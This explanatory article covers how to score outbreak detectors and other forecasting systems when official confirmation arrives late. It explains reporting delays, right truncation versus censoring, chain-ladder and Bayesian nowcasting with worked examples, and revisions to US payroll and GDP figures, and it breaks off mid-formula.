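# Training and evaluating AI systems when ground truth arrives late through official confirmation

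## How an event becomes an official label

Developers train and test many AI systems on outcomes that count only once an institution has confirmed them. In an official confirmation, an institution declares that an event happened or announces its decision on a question. For example, a health ministry confirms an outbreak, a court gives judgment, or a statistics office publishes a growth figure. Until then, nobody can score the system's answer. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period" and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions.

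Disease outbreak detection is a convenient case to study because both the software's alerts and the official notices are dated. Event-based surveillance is epidemiologists' term for searching news reports, social media and other informal sources for signs of disease, and software now does much of the searching. More than 110 countries use the World Health Organization (WHO) system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, according to the news column *Public health round-up* (2025).

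### An outbreak detector scored against official notices

PADI-web is a French system of this kind for animal diseases. *Web monitoring of emerging animal infectious diseases* (Arsevska, Valentin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the software searches Google News for disease names and for pairings of an animal with a symptom, such as "wild boar mortality". A trained classifier then picks out the disease, place, date, host animal and number of cases in each article. The result is a "signal", which stays unverified until a person checks it. The training data also depended on official confirmation. The team collected articles about outbreaks that countries had notified to the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) and kept those that had appeared before the notice, so the set left out articles about outbreaks that no country ever notified.

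*Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza* (Valentin, Boudoua and colleagues, 2023) compared PADI-web and HealthMap, a similar tool with human moderators, against the official record of bird flu from July 2018 to June 2019. Two epidemiologists read the relevant English-language articles the tools had collected, listed every event in them, and looked for each event in a United Nations database of officially notified outbreaks. They then counted the days between each tool's first article on an event and the official notice.

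| | PADI-web | HealthMap |
|---|---|---|
| Events found | 230 | 68 |
| Matched to an official notice | 199 | 60 |
| Never matched | 31 | 8 |
| Found before the official notice | 47 | 26 |
| Range of timing | 112 days before to 39 days after | 46 days before to 66 days after |
| Share of the 351 official outbreaks found | 57% | 17% |

In most of the early finds, a local or national veterinary authority had already acknowledged the outbreak, a newspaper had reported it, and the tool picked up the newspaper report before the international notice arrived. The tool seldom detected a disease before any official did, but its earlier warning is useful to governments abroad.

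The 31 unmatched events are harder to interpret. Some may have been false alerts, some may have been suspicions that a laboratory test later refuted, and some may have been real local outbreaks that the country did not report internationally. Valentin and colleagues therefore hold that nobody can calculate the tools' specificity, the share of non-events that a detector correctly does not flag. Between 87% and 100% of the events that PADI-web found were real, depending on how many of the 31 were false, and the official record cannot narrow that range. Unmatched events were also much more common among PADI-web's wild-bird events (13 of 29) than among its domestic-bird events (15 of 189). Either news about wild birds is less reliable or official reporting on them is less complete, and the comparison does not show which.

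### The stages and the time they take

An avian influenza outbreak starts with an occurrence, when the virus infects a flock. Detection happens when somebody notices sick or dead birds, and reporting happens when that person tells the veterinary authority. The authority takes samples, and confirmation follows if a laboratory finds the virus. A national delegate then submits the outbreak to WOAH, which validates it and publishes it in its public database, WAHIS. Later reports may revise the entry by adding to it or correcting it. Xiang and Zhu (2026) note in *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts* that each step between detection and publication takes time, and that this time varies with the country, the host species and the workload.

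Reporting delay is the time between an event and its appearance in the record being used. An outbreak that begins on March 1 and enters WAHIS on March 15 has a delay of 14 days. Xiang and Zhu found that this was also the median delay for bird flu outbreaks since 2017. About 10% of delays were longer than 56 days, and 1% were longer than 229 days.

Some of the delay comes from the reporting rules. Arsevska and colleagues explain that a country must notify WOAH immediately when a listed disease first occurs, but it covers further spread in follow-up reports and sends only six-monthly summaries for a disease already established on its territory. Local practice also contributes. When African swine fever reached Georgia in 2007, vets mostly diagnosed it by its symptoms and sent few cases to a laboratory. The first cases appeared before May, and official confirmation came in June.

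Slow official confirmation also makes a detector look faster. *Media-Derived Epidemic Intelligence for Avian Influenza*, by Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues, used a language model to sort some 85,000 news items from 28 European countries, published between 2021 and early 2026. It reports a median lead over official notification of 13 days in France and 14 in Germany. But it counts the lead from the outbreak date given in an article, not the article's publication date. The median difference between those outbreak dates and the official onset dates was zero days, so the lead is close to the official reporting delay by construction. An article published after the official notice could still be credited with a two-week lead. The calculation also excludes every match with a negative lead, and is reported without a count of unconfirmed alerts.

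*Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System* (Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues, 2026) separates two measures: the time from the true start of an outbreak to the alert, and the time from the alert to the official report. Late official reports inflate the second. A very early alert may also concern something else, so finds like the one 112 days ahead call for caution. As another yardstick, the paper estimates the interval between the earliest genetic evidence that the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had arrived in a country and a detectable rise in case counts there. The median across 117 countries was 28 days, and an alert inside that interval can reasonably be called early. But countries that sequence more samples tended to have earlier start dates and longer intervals, so this yardstick also depends partly on how much sequencing laboratories did.

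### Labels that come late

An official label may arrive late, never arrive, or change after it arrives, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

Lateness is the easiest problem to measure. At the end of a week, the World Animal Health Information System (WAHIS) contained only 7.6% of the bird flu outbreaks that countries would report for that week within a year. The share rose to 78.2% after four weeks and 90.1% after eight. In any week, someone who took the latest count at face value would think the epidemic was collapsing.

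Outbreaks that have begun but are not yet in WAHIS are an example of right truncation. Recent events with long delays are missing from the data, so the observed delays look too short. A case is right-censored when someone knows of it and is following it but its outcome has not arrived, such as a sample that a laboratory logged on Monday and has no result for by Friday. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing truncation with censoring.

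Suppose ten outbreaks begin on the same day. The authority will publish five after 5 days and the other five after 25, so the average delay is 15 days. On day 10, an analyst who has only the published record sees five outbreaks, each with a delay of 5 days, and no sign of the others. An analyst whose list also includes the five pending outbreaks knows that half of the delays exceed 10 days, but not by how much.

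Censored and truncated data require different calculations. Let *f*(*d*) be the probability of a delay of exactly *d* days and *F*(*s*) the probability of a delay of at most *s* days, and consider an event that began *s* days ago. In censored data, a pending case enters the calculation as 1 − *F*(*s*), the probability that the delay is longer than *s* days. Truncated data contain no pending cases, so the analyst instead replaces *f*(*d*) with *f*(*d*)/*F*(*s*) for each recorded case, because an event with a delay longer than *s* days could not have entered the data. Discarding pending cases, as people often do to tidy a dataset, turns censored data into truncated data and makes the estimated delay too short, as Charniga and colleagues point out.

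The same outbreak can be truncated in one dataset and censored in another. Before the official notice, it is absent from WAHIS (truncated), but if PADI-web has flagged it, the tool's log holds a dated alert with no outcome yet (censored). A developer who keeps every alert therefore has pending cases that the official database lacks. For outbreaks that PADI-web missed, the developer has to wait for the notice or estimate their number from past delays.

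### Labels that never come, and labels that change

Some events are never confirmed, and neither waiting nor estimating from past delays helps with these. Ascertainment is the share of events that institutions ever report or confirm. If 100 flocks fall ill and the authority eventually confirms 75, ascertainment is 75%. Xiang and Zhu tested this limit in a simulation by deleting a quarter of the true outbreaks before anyone could report them. Their method recovered the eventual official total but missed the deleted outbreaks, and no other method using the same database could have done better. Estimating how many events go unreported requires information from outside the database, such as an independent check on a sample of cases.

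A count from outside the official system can't always be used to estimate how many cases that system missed. Dhakal, Quigley and colleagues (2025) found that news articles gathered by the AI scanner EPIWATCH yielded more than 28,000 dengue cases in Nepal between October 2021 and September 2022, while the official system of reporting hospitals recorded 8,923. But the scanner found fewer cases of malaria and scrub typhus than the hospitals did. Neither count gives the true number of cases. Treating the scanner's count as the true total would imply that the hospitals caught less than a third of dengue cases but more than 100% of malaria and scrub typhus cases.

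Very often nobody checks an alert. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that South Sudan's alert system received 414,057 alerts after August 2023. Staff verified 7% of them and confirmed nine outbreaks. It would be a mistake to label the unchecked 93% as false alarms in a training set.

When a label can change, researchers need a copy of the data as they stood on a given day, which statisticians call a vintage. The WAHIS extract that Xiang and Zhu used has no version history. It contains only the final recorded onset date of each outbreak and omits deleted records. Xiang and Zhu could reconstruct when each surviving outbreak became visible, but not the onset date given in its first report.

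### The event and the ruling on it

An official confirmation is a decision made under rules, so it can differ from what happened. Under the WHO definition that Shen and colleagues quote, a person with a positive nucleic acid test is a confirmed COVID-19 case regardless of symptoms or history. A contaminated sample can therefore produce a confirmed case, while someone who was ill at home and never took a test is not counted. An event can also be filed under a category that doesn't fit it. When H5N1 bird flu spread to dairy cattle, officials filed the notices under the label for birds other than poultry because there was no label for cattle yet, so a model trained on that label would have learned partly from cattle outbreaks.

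Institutions also differ over what counts as an event. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) describes how staff of the Korean disease control agency used the WHO's system from June to October 2023 to narrow 99,945 articles to 2,844 signals and then to 425 events, meaning possible threats to public health in South Korea. They identified eight of these events 5 to 41 days before the WHO posted them. But five events that the WHO posted did not qualify as events by the Korean agency's standards, so a detector that flagged those five would be correct only if it were graded against the WHO's list.

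An unconfirmed alert may be a false alarm, or it may be an event that nobody certified. *Using open-source intelligence to identify early signals of COVID-19 in Indonesia* (Thamtono, Moa and MacIntyre, 2021) describes news reports of 30 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause from before March 2, 2020, when Indonesia identified its first COVID-19 cases. The paper suggests that the virus may already have been circulating unrecognized. But pneumonia has many causes, and news reports cannot establish which of the 30 cases, if any, were COVID-19. Some kinds of event have no official list at all. *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022* (Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues, 2025) describes 310 outbreaks of unknown cause from EPIWATCH's data, and no other global surveillance of such outbreaks exists.

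How an evaluator treats an unconfirmed alert directly affects the system's score. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A detector that gives an outbreak a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the outbreak is real and 0.64 if it is not. If the evaluator enters a 0 because no confirmation has arrived, the score is 0.64 whether the laboratory is still testing, the flock was healthy, or the birds died and nobody sent a sample. If confirmation arrives a month later, the score for the same forecast falls to 0.04.

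The effect is easy to overlook when events are rare. In the German districts that Paudyal and colleagues studied, outbreaks occurred in 0.91% of district-weeks, and their models had Brier scores of about 0.009. A forecaster who always gave a probability of zero would have scored about the same, and would have scored better if some real outbreaks had gone unconfirmed.

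## Estimating events that have happened but are not yet reported

A nowcast is an estimate of how many events have already happened, including those not yet recorded. The methods come from insurance. A car insurer must hold money for accidents that its customers have had but not yet claimed for, and actuaries estimate the amount from how quickly claims arrived for earlier periods. Epidemiologists later applied the same reasoning to HIV, food poisoning, influenza, malaria and dengue, as Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) recount in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*.

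### The reporting triangle

An analyst first sorts the events into a reporting triangle, a table of counts by event date and delay. In a monthly table, the entry *n*(*t*, *d*) is the number of events that happened in month *t* and entered the record *d* months later. The eventual total for month *t* is the sum of its row:

*N*(*t*) = *n*(*t*, 0) + *n*(*t*, 1) + … + *n*(*t*, *D*)

Here *D* is the longest delay. The older rows are complete. Each more recent row lacks one more entry because those reports have not yet arrived, so the filled entries form a triangle. The events can be insurance claims, bird flu outbreaks or AI incidents, as long as each has a date when it happened and a date when it was recorded.

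Suppose a veterinary authority lists outbreaks by the month in which they began, and every outbreak is listed within two months. The table below shows its record on April 30, with running totals along each row. January's total of 20, for example, consists of 10 outbreaks reported in January, 6 in February and 4 in March.

| Outbreaks that began in | Reported by the end of that month | One month later | Two months later | Nowcast of the total |
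|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| February | 12 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| March | 14 | 22 | | 27.7 |
| April | 15 | | | 29.9 |

Each column compares the months at the same age, and in every column the number of recorded outbreaks rises from one month to the next. However, the latest counts for each month (20, 24, 22 and 15) seem to fall after February.

### Completion factors

To estimate a final count, the analyst multiplies the partial count by a completion factor calculated from earlier months that have already gone through the same wait. January, February and March have each had at least one extra month for reports to arrive. In the first extra month, their combined count rose from 36 outbreaks (10 + 12 + 14) to 57 (16 + 19 + 22), a factor of 57/36, or about 1.58. In the second extra month, the combined count for January and February rose from 35 to 44, a factor of 44/35,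 or about 1.26.

Multiplying the March count by the later factor gives 22 × 44/35 = 27.7. Multiplying the April count by both factors gives 15 × 57/36 × 44/35 = 29.9. The nowcast for the four months is therefore 20, 24, 27.7 and 29.9. Outbreaks probably rose by about a quarter from February to April, although the raw counts fell by more than a third.

Actuaries call this method the chain ladder. The same calculation works with shares instead of factors. About 50% of outbreaks enter the record by the end of the month in which they begin and about 80% by the end of the next, and dividing 15 by the first share (0.502) again gives 29.9. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned this version into free software called baselinenowcast, which they describe in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. They meant it for health agencies that find the more elaborate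 methods too hard to use, and as a benchmark for people who develop those methods. Its estimates improved on the uncorrected counts in every case they tried, including COVID-19 hospitalizations in Germany and norovirus in the United Kingdom.

Factors can be much larger than in this example. In Xiang and Zhu's bird flu data, 7.6% of outbreaks had been reported by the end of the first week. That implies a factor of about 13, so one extra report would add about 13 outbreaks to the estimate. After four weeks, the factor falls to 1.28.

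### Months with no reports

Multiplication fails when the partial count is zero. If the authority had received no reports of April outbreaks by April 30, the nowcast would be 0 × 1.99 = 0, even though about half of all reports normally arrive later.

The actuaries Ronald Bornhuetter and Ronald Ferguson published a repair in 1972. Their method leaves the reported count as it is and adds an estimate of the missing part from a prior expectation, a figure for the whole month that the analyst settles on before looking at the month's reports. An insurer can take this figure from the premiums it has collected and the claims it usually pays on them. A health agency could use the average for the same month in earlier years. If *R* is the number reported so far, *E* the prior expectation and *p* the share of reports that normally arrive by this point, the estimate is:

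*R* + *E* × (1 − *p*)

With a prior expectation of 24 outbreaks and *p* = 0.502, the estimate for an April with no reports is 0 + 24 × 0.498 = 11.9. For an April with 15 reports, the estimate is 26.9, below the chain ladder's 29.9.

The formula is equivalent to a weighted average in which the chain-ladder estimate has weight *p* and the prior expectation has weight 1 − *p*. The weight on the expectation starts high and falls to zero once all the reports are in. This keeps early estimates steady, which suits an insurer, but makes them slow to reflect a sudden rise. If 24 reports had arrived by April 30, the chain ladder would give 47.8 outbreaks and the Bornhuetter-Ferguson formula only 35.9. A health agency watching for outbreaks may prefer the chain-ladder estimate even though it is noisier.

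### Estimating the delays without truncation bias

All of these calculations depend on knowing how long reports take, and the reports already on file make the delay look too short. Of the authority's 81 reports on file, 51 arrived in the month of the outbreak, 21 a month later and 9 two months later, which suggests that 63% arrive in the first month and that the average delay is 0.48 months. These figures are biased by right truncation, because the April outbreaks on file could only have a delay of zero, and the March outbreaks only zero or one. If the analyst used these shares, the nowcast would be 24.8 for March and 23.8 for April, and the rise would disappear. Early warning is most useful while an epidemic is growing, and Charniga and colleagues point out that the bias is largest then, because recent cases make up more of the data.

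A remedy is to compare each delay only with events that were old enough to show it. Tariq, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcast-It*, do this with a quantity called the reverse-time hazard. For a delay of *x* months it is:

*g*(*x*) = (number of events with a delay of exactly *x*) / (number of events with a delay of at most *x*)

Both numbers leave out any month too recent for a delay of *x* to have appeared. For a delay of one month, the count covers January to March and gives 21/57. For two months, it covers January and February and gives 9/44. The share of outbreaks that enter the record in their first month is (1 − 21/57) × (1 − 9/44) = 36/57 × 35/44, or 0.502. The fractions 36/57 and 35/44 are the reciprocals of the completion factors, so the chain ladder automatically corrects for truncation. The corrected average delay is 0.70 months.

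Many newer models use the ordinary hazard of being reported, which is the probability that an event enters the record at delay *d*, given that it had not done so earlier. In the example this is 0.50 in the first month and 0.59 in the second. In the last month it is 1, because no delay is longer than two months. The probability of a delay of exactly *d* is:

*p*(*d*) = *h*(*d*) × (1 − *h*(0)) × (1 − *h*(1)) × … × (1 − *h*(*d* − 1))

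A tool that logs its own alerts can estimate *h*(*d*) directly, by dividing the number of alerts confirmed at delay *d* by the number still pending just before *d*. With only an official database, a model has to estimate the number of pending events and the hazard together. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (Lison, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) does this with a model in which the hazard can vary with the day of the week and drift from week to week, so that a drop in reporting on a Sunday is not mistaken for a fall in infections.

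Another option is to assume that the delays follow a standard curve, such as the gamma, lognormal or Weibull distribution, and to fit it with the *f*(*d*)/*F*(*s*) correction for truncated data. Charniga and colleagues advise fitting several curves and comparing them. They also report that in simulated epidemics with very fast growth and long delays, even the correction method they recommend estimated the average delay poorly.

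### Bayesian models

The chain ladder as described so far gives a single number, but a health agency also needs to know how far off it might be. Bayesian models give a range by starting with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity and updating it with the data.

Bastos, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data*, describe a model of this kind that Brazilian authorities use. Each entry in the triangle follows a negative binomial distribution with mean *λ*(*t*, *d*) and variance *λ* + *λ*²/*φ*. The simpler Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, and disease counts usually vary more than that, so the model has an extra parameter *φ* to absorb the difference. The mean has one term for the week and one for the delay:

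log *λ*(*t*, *d*) = *μ* + *α*(*t*) + *β*(*d*)

Actuaries showed in the 1990s that the chain ladder has the same underlying structure. Bastos and colleagues add smoothing over time by assuming that *α*(*t*) is normally distributed around the previous week's value. The estimate for a week with few reports therefore also draws on the weeks before it. This also solves the problem of zeros, since recent weeks replace the actuary's prior expectation. The computer then draws many plausible sets of parameters, fills in the missing entries for each set and adds up the rows. The middle 95% of the resulting totals form a 95% prediction interval.

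Many health agencies smooth the case counts and then use them to calculate how fast an infection is spreading. Lison and colleagues found in simulated outbreaks that when delays were long, this smoothing could bias both the counts and the estimated speed of spread. They avoided the bias by estimating everything in one model.

Delays also change during an epidemic. *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* (Stoner, Economou and Halliday, 2019, revised November 2020) examines hospital deaths in England. In several regions, the share of deaths that hospitals reported within two days rose from around 50% to around 70% over two weeks in April 2020. The correct completion factor therefore fell from about 2 to about 1.43, and using the old factor would have overestimated deaths by about 40%.

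Tariq and colleagues deal with such changes by estimating delays from only the most recent weeks. A short window adapts quickly but contains fewer reports, so they try several lengths and compare the errors. Stoner and colleagues instead let the share reported by each delay vary smoothly over time and by weekday. They also model the total for each day and then divide it among the delays. On an unusually bad day, the counts at all delays tend to be high, and a model that treats them as independent does not capture this.

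*Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) describes a method that uses past data and details of individual events to learn how events occur and how people report them. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project in which several teams estimate each COVID-19 variant's share of infections for every day from 31 days back to 10 days ahead. Laboratories often submit genetic sequences weeks after a clinic takes the sample. If the delay were the same for all variants, the missing sequences would make the estimated shares less precise but not biased, so delays affect a nowcast of shares less than a nowcast of counts.

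### Rises that the raw counts hid

In Rio de Janeiro, fewer than half of dengue cases reached the database within a week, and at most 90% did so within nine weeks. Bastos and colleagues ran their model on the data that had been available in each week of the 2012 outbreak. The raw counts appeared to fall sharply in the week the outbreak peaked. The nowcasts followed both the rise and the later fall, although their intervals missed some weekly totals.

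Their example from the state of Paraná shows how much time a nowcast can save. Brazil tracks severe acute respiratory illness, which includes bad cases of influenza, and the state's epidemic threshold was 64.6 cases a week. At the end of week 14 of 2017, the database held 59 cases for week 13, but the nowcast indicated that the state had probably crossed the threshold. The recorded count for week 13 passed it only two weeks later, at the end of week 16, and eventually reached 71. By the time of the paper, the dengue version of the nowcast was part of a warning system in 790 Brazilian municipalities.

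*Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2021) tested a more flexible model on COVID-19 deaths in Brazil. In November 2020, the raw data implied that the epidemic was shrinking, with each infected person infecting fewer than one other on average. Both the nowcast and the later, complete data put that number above one.

The team also asked 36 epidemiologists to estimate the true daily deaths on two dates from the incomplete data. On October 8, when deaths really were falling, the experts' median estimate was off by 55 deaths a day and the model's by 13. On November 19, when deaths were rising but the incomplete counts were falling, the model did only about as well as the experts' median, with errors of 72 and 73. Individual experts were overconfident, and only 36% of their ranges for the first date and 50% for the second contained the true value.

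### How reliable the intervals are

Coverage is the share of prediction intervals that contain the final count, which should be 95% for 95% intervals. Stoner and colleagues compared five models by simulating a run of each one on every day from April 15 to May 4, 2020, using only the data available that day. The table gives the results for same-day estimates of hospital deaths in seven English regions, or 140 estimates per model. NobBS is a Bayesian package by another team.

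| Model | Typical error (deaths) | Average overestimate | Average width of 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoner and colleagues, full model | 13 | 2 | 48 | 96% |
| Stoner and colleagues, simplified | 12 | 3 | 58 | 99% |
| Based on Bastos and colleagues | 17 | 10 | 79 | 99% |
| NobBS | 19 | 13 | 83 | 98% |
| NobBS, 14-day window | 18 | 10 | 70 | 97% |

All five intervals were wide enough, and the full model's were the narrowest. But deaths were falling throughout the test, and the models might have ranked differently if deaths had been rising. Stoner and colleagues suspect that the other teams' models overestimated because they smooth each day's estimate toward the previous day's, which pulls the estimate up during a decline. In Brazil, Hawryluk and colleagues found that NobBS predicted about as well as most versions of their own model.

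A much harder test took place in Germany, where eight teams submitted nowcasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations every day from November 22, 2021 to April 29, 2022. Wolffram and colleagues registered the rules of the comparison in advance. Germany counted each hospitalization under the date on which a health office registered the patient's positive test, which could be long before the patient went to hospital. A same-day figure therefore included only 50% to 60% of the eventual total. After two weeks it included about 85%, and after 70 days more than 3% was still missing.

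The government nevertheless tied restrictions to the uncorrected same-day figure, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 hospitalizations per 100,000 people. The same-day figure included more than 75% of the eventual total in Bremen but less than 50% in Saxony. A same-day figure of 3 therefore corresponded to an eventual total of fewer than 4 hospitalizations per 100,000 people in Bremen and more than 6 in Saxony.

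The organizers scored each interval by its width, plus a penalty if the final value fell outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the final value and the nearest end of the interval. An interval from 20 to 40 scores 20 if the final value falls inside it, and 20 + 40 × 5 = 220 if the final value is 45. Lower scores are better, so this method discourages both very wide intervals and intervals so narrow that they usually miss the final value.

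Most models cut the error of the uncorrected figures by about 80% on a weighted average of such scores, and the best, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, cut it by about 90%. But nearly all the intervals were too narrow, and the problem was worst for older dates, which should be easier to estimate. Some models' intervals for dates 28 days back rarely contained the final value.

The main reason was the maximum delay. Most teams assumed that no report would arrive after about 40 days, so they ignored later additions. The Ilmenau team allowed 84 days. It also based its intervals on the errors of its earlier nowcasts instead of the model's theoretical uncertainty. The only other team to base its intervals on past errors, from Karlsruhe, had good coverage for recent dates even though its central estimates were worse than average. The baselinenowcast software, which builds on the Karlsruhe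 model, uses the same approach. For a maximum delay of 40 days, it uses the last 120 days of data, half to estimate delays and half to measure past errors.

The German and English results differ partly because the studies defined the correct answer differently. Stoner and colleagues scored their models against deaths reported within 14 days, so later reports could not affect the scores. The German models had to predict the figures as they would stand on August 8, 2022, after at least 100 days of additions. Coverage improved when Wolffram and colleagues rescored the nowcasts against hospitalizations reported within 40 days, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing the cutoff for late reports.

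Intervals with good coverage can also be too wide to be useful. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes the models that the UK Health Security Agency ran during that outbreak. Two versions had 95% intervals that covered 94% of the final counts by date of sample. The version that assumed a Weibull curve for the delays had an interval score of 3.27. The other let the data determine the curve and scored above 10¹⁷, because the upper ends of some intervals were absurdly high.

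### What a nowcast assumes

All these methods require the date of each event. In England, health teams at first asked every mpox patient when their symptoms began. As cases mounted, the questionnaire became optional, and the share of cases with an onset date fell from over 90% before June 2022 to around 50% from mid-July. Growth in the count of dated cases slowed while the epidemic was probably still growing. Between mid-June and mid-July, the nowcasts by onset date were first too high and then too low, and Overton and colleagues excluded June when they calculated coverage for onset dates.

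Lison and colleagues point out that leaving out the undated cases doesn't help if their share is changing. Their model estimates the missing dates together with the delays. Sometimes the only solution is to use another date. In Rio, so many dengue onset dates were missing that Bastos and colleagues used the day a doctor filled in the form, so the delay they measured leaves out the time between falling ill and seeing a doctor.

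Nowcasting also requires past delays to be a good guide to current ones. In November 2021, hospitals in Saxony were overwhelmed and their reporting suddenly slowed. Most of the German models produced nowcasts that were far too low, because the delayed reports looked the same as a fall in patient numbers. Staff warned the mpox team that from June 30, 2022, laboratories would take a day longer to process samples, so the team added a day to all earlier delays to match. Coverage by sample date rose from 91% to 94%. The team also added two days to the delays for onset dates, because staff often entered these dates after the case. This reduced the bias but worsened the interval score from 1.28 to 1.82, so the benefit of this change is less clear.

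Learning the delays also requires some complete rows. Stoner and colleagues note that without a maximum delay, no total is ever known for certain, and the data alone cannot determine the model. With a record that is only six months old, an analyst cannot tell whether 5% or 50% of reports take longer than six months, and has to get that information from another source, such as an older record of similar events.

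The next assumption is that ascertainment, the share of real events that the record captures, stays constant. Otherwise, the trend in a nowcast won't match the trend in real events. Suppose that 40 flocks fall ill every month and the authority's ascertainment drops from 75% to 50% because it has cut its laboratory budget. A perfect nowcast would fall from 30 to 20 even though just as many flocks were falling ill. Lison and colleagues make the same point about estimates of how fast an infection spreads. Missing a constant share of cases has little effect on these estimates, but a slow change in the share causes a small, lasting bias, and a sudden change causes a larger, temporary one.

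Finally, nowcasting requires enough events. When the average is 15 reports a month, chance will often produce 11 or 19. With 11 reports by April 30, the April nowcast in the example would have been 21.9 instead of 29.9, and the analyst would have announced a fall. Pooling data helps if the delays are similar. Overton and colleagues estimated one delay pattern for all of England because most regions outside London had few cases, and baselinenowcast can use delays estimated from another dataset. But pooling doesn't identify which pending alerts will turn out to be real, so a classifier that needs a label for each alert requires a delay model for individual labels.

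## When official figures are revised after publication

Backfill is statisticians' term for later additions and corrections to a published figure. In a count of outbreaks or insurance claims, late reports mostly add to the total. Many economic statistics are estimates from surveys, so new information can raise or lower them, or even change their sign.

The US payroll figure, the monthly change in the number of jobs outside farming, shows how far revisions can go. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys 121,000 employers and publishes a first estimate about three weeks after the pay period it asks about. According to Horrigan's *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*, about 60% of firms reply in time for that estimate, 90% for the second, a month later, and 95% for the third. Once a year, the BLS also resets the series to match unemployment-insurance tax records, which cover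 nearly all employers. The table gives the 2025 figures in thousands of jobs, with publication dates from nteract's *The jobs report has a second draft*. The last column is a vintage, the whole series as it stood on March 6, 2026.

| Month of 2025 | First estimate | Third estimate | March 2026 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 143 | 111 | −48 |
| February | 151 | 102 | 42 |
| March | 228 | 120 | 67 |
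| April | 177 | 158 | 108 |
| May | 139 | 19 | 13 |
| June | 147 | −13 | −20 |
| July | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| August | 22 | −26 | −70 |
| September | 119 | 108 | 76 |
| October | none | −173 | −140 |
| November | 64 | 41 | 41 |
| December | 50 | −17 | −17 |

Revisions turned June's reported gain of 147,000 jobs into a loss. Most of the change came with the second estimate, and Horrigan attributes about 40% of that revision to late reports from state and local government education. Completion factors don't work for a series like this, because June's factor would be negative. Economists instead use the revision, which is the later figure minus the earlier one.

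The annual reset caused most of the difference between the last two columns. It lowered the estimate of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published that February. This was little more than half a percent of all jobs, although the average over the previous ten years was 0.2%, according to the Bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). An error that is small relative to total jobs can be large relative to job growth. The estimate of job growth in 2025 fell from 584,000 to 181,000, and a month later to 116,000.

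Even the March 2026 vintage isn't final. In June 2026, Axios' *The labor market's quiet upgrade* (2026) reported an economist's estimate that the economy had created about 230,000 more jobs through the end of 2025 than the official data showed. But the Bureau's preliminary revision later lowered the payroll level for March 2026 by 79,000, as Sheehan (2026) reports in *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*. The final correction is due in February 2027.

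Gross domestic product (GDP) figures are revised even more often. In the sample that *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) used, the statistics office had revised 99.1% of the quarterly US figures, about ten times each on average. The largest revision to annual growth, 15.1 percentage points, came with a 2023 overhaul of the national accounts. Revisions of that size reflect changes in accounting more than news about the economy, so an analyst should take both figures in a growth calculation from the same vintage. Analysts can find past vintages in archives such as the one at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) relies on and which has quarterly vintages from 1947 onward.

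### News or noise

Whether anyone can correct a first figure before it is revised depends on the kind of error it contains. A revision is "news" if it reflects information that arrived later, so nobody could have predicted it from the first figure. It is "noise" if the first figure was the true value plus a random measurement error. Noise is partly predictable, because an unusually high first figure probably contains a positive error and will tend to be revised down.

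Let *p* be the first (preliminary) figure and *f* the final one. Two regressions distinguish the cases:

*f* − *p* = *a* + *b* × *p* + error

*f* − *p* = *a*′ + *c* × *f* + error

If revisions are pure news, *a* and *b* are zero in the first regression. If they are pure noise, *a*′ and *c* are zero in the second.

If the first growth figures for four quarters are 1, 1, 3 and 3 percent and the final figures are 0, 2, 2 and 4, the revisions are −1, +1, −1 and +1. They average zero whether the first figure was 1 or 3, so *b* is zero and the revisions are news. If the two sets are swapped, the first figures are 0, 2, 2 and 4 and the final figures are 1, 1, 3 and 3. The revisions are now unrelated to the final figures, which makes them noise, and the first regression gives *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5. The best estimate of the final figure is then 1 + 0.5 × *p*. This correctly changes a first figure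 of 4 to 3 and a first figure of 0 to 1. It leaves the 2s unchanged, and the average squared error falls from 1 to 0.5.

Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, found large revisions to US gross national product, a measure similar to GDP. After a first estimate of zero growth, one could be only 80% confident that the final annual rate would lie between −2.8% and +2.8%. But the revisions were unpredictable, so Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that the first estimates used the available information efficiently. *Measuring Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (2020) found a similar result for US GDP. It treated the first growth figure as a forecast of the figure published three years later, and its statistical models could not improve on that forecast.

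A revision can contain both kinds of error. *Can GDP measurement be further improved?* (2018) splits the total revision after *l* releases into two parts:

total revision = (*ν*(1) + … + *ν*(*l* − 1)) + (*ζ*(*l*) − *ζ*(1))

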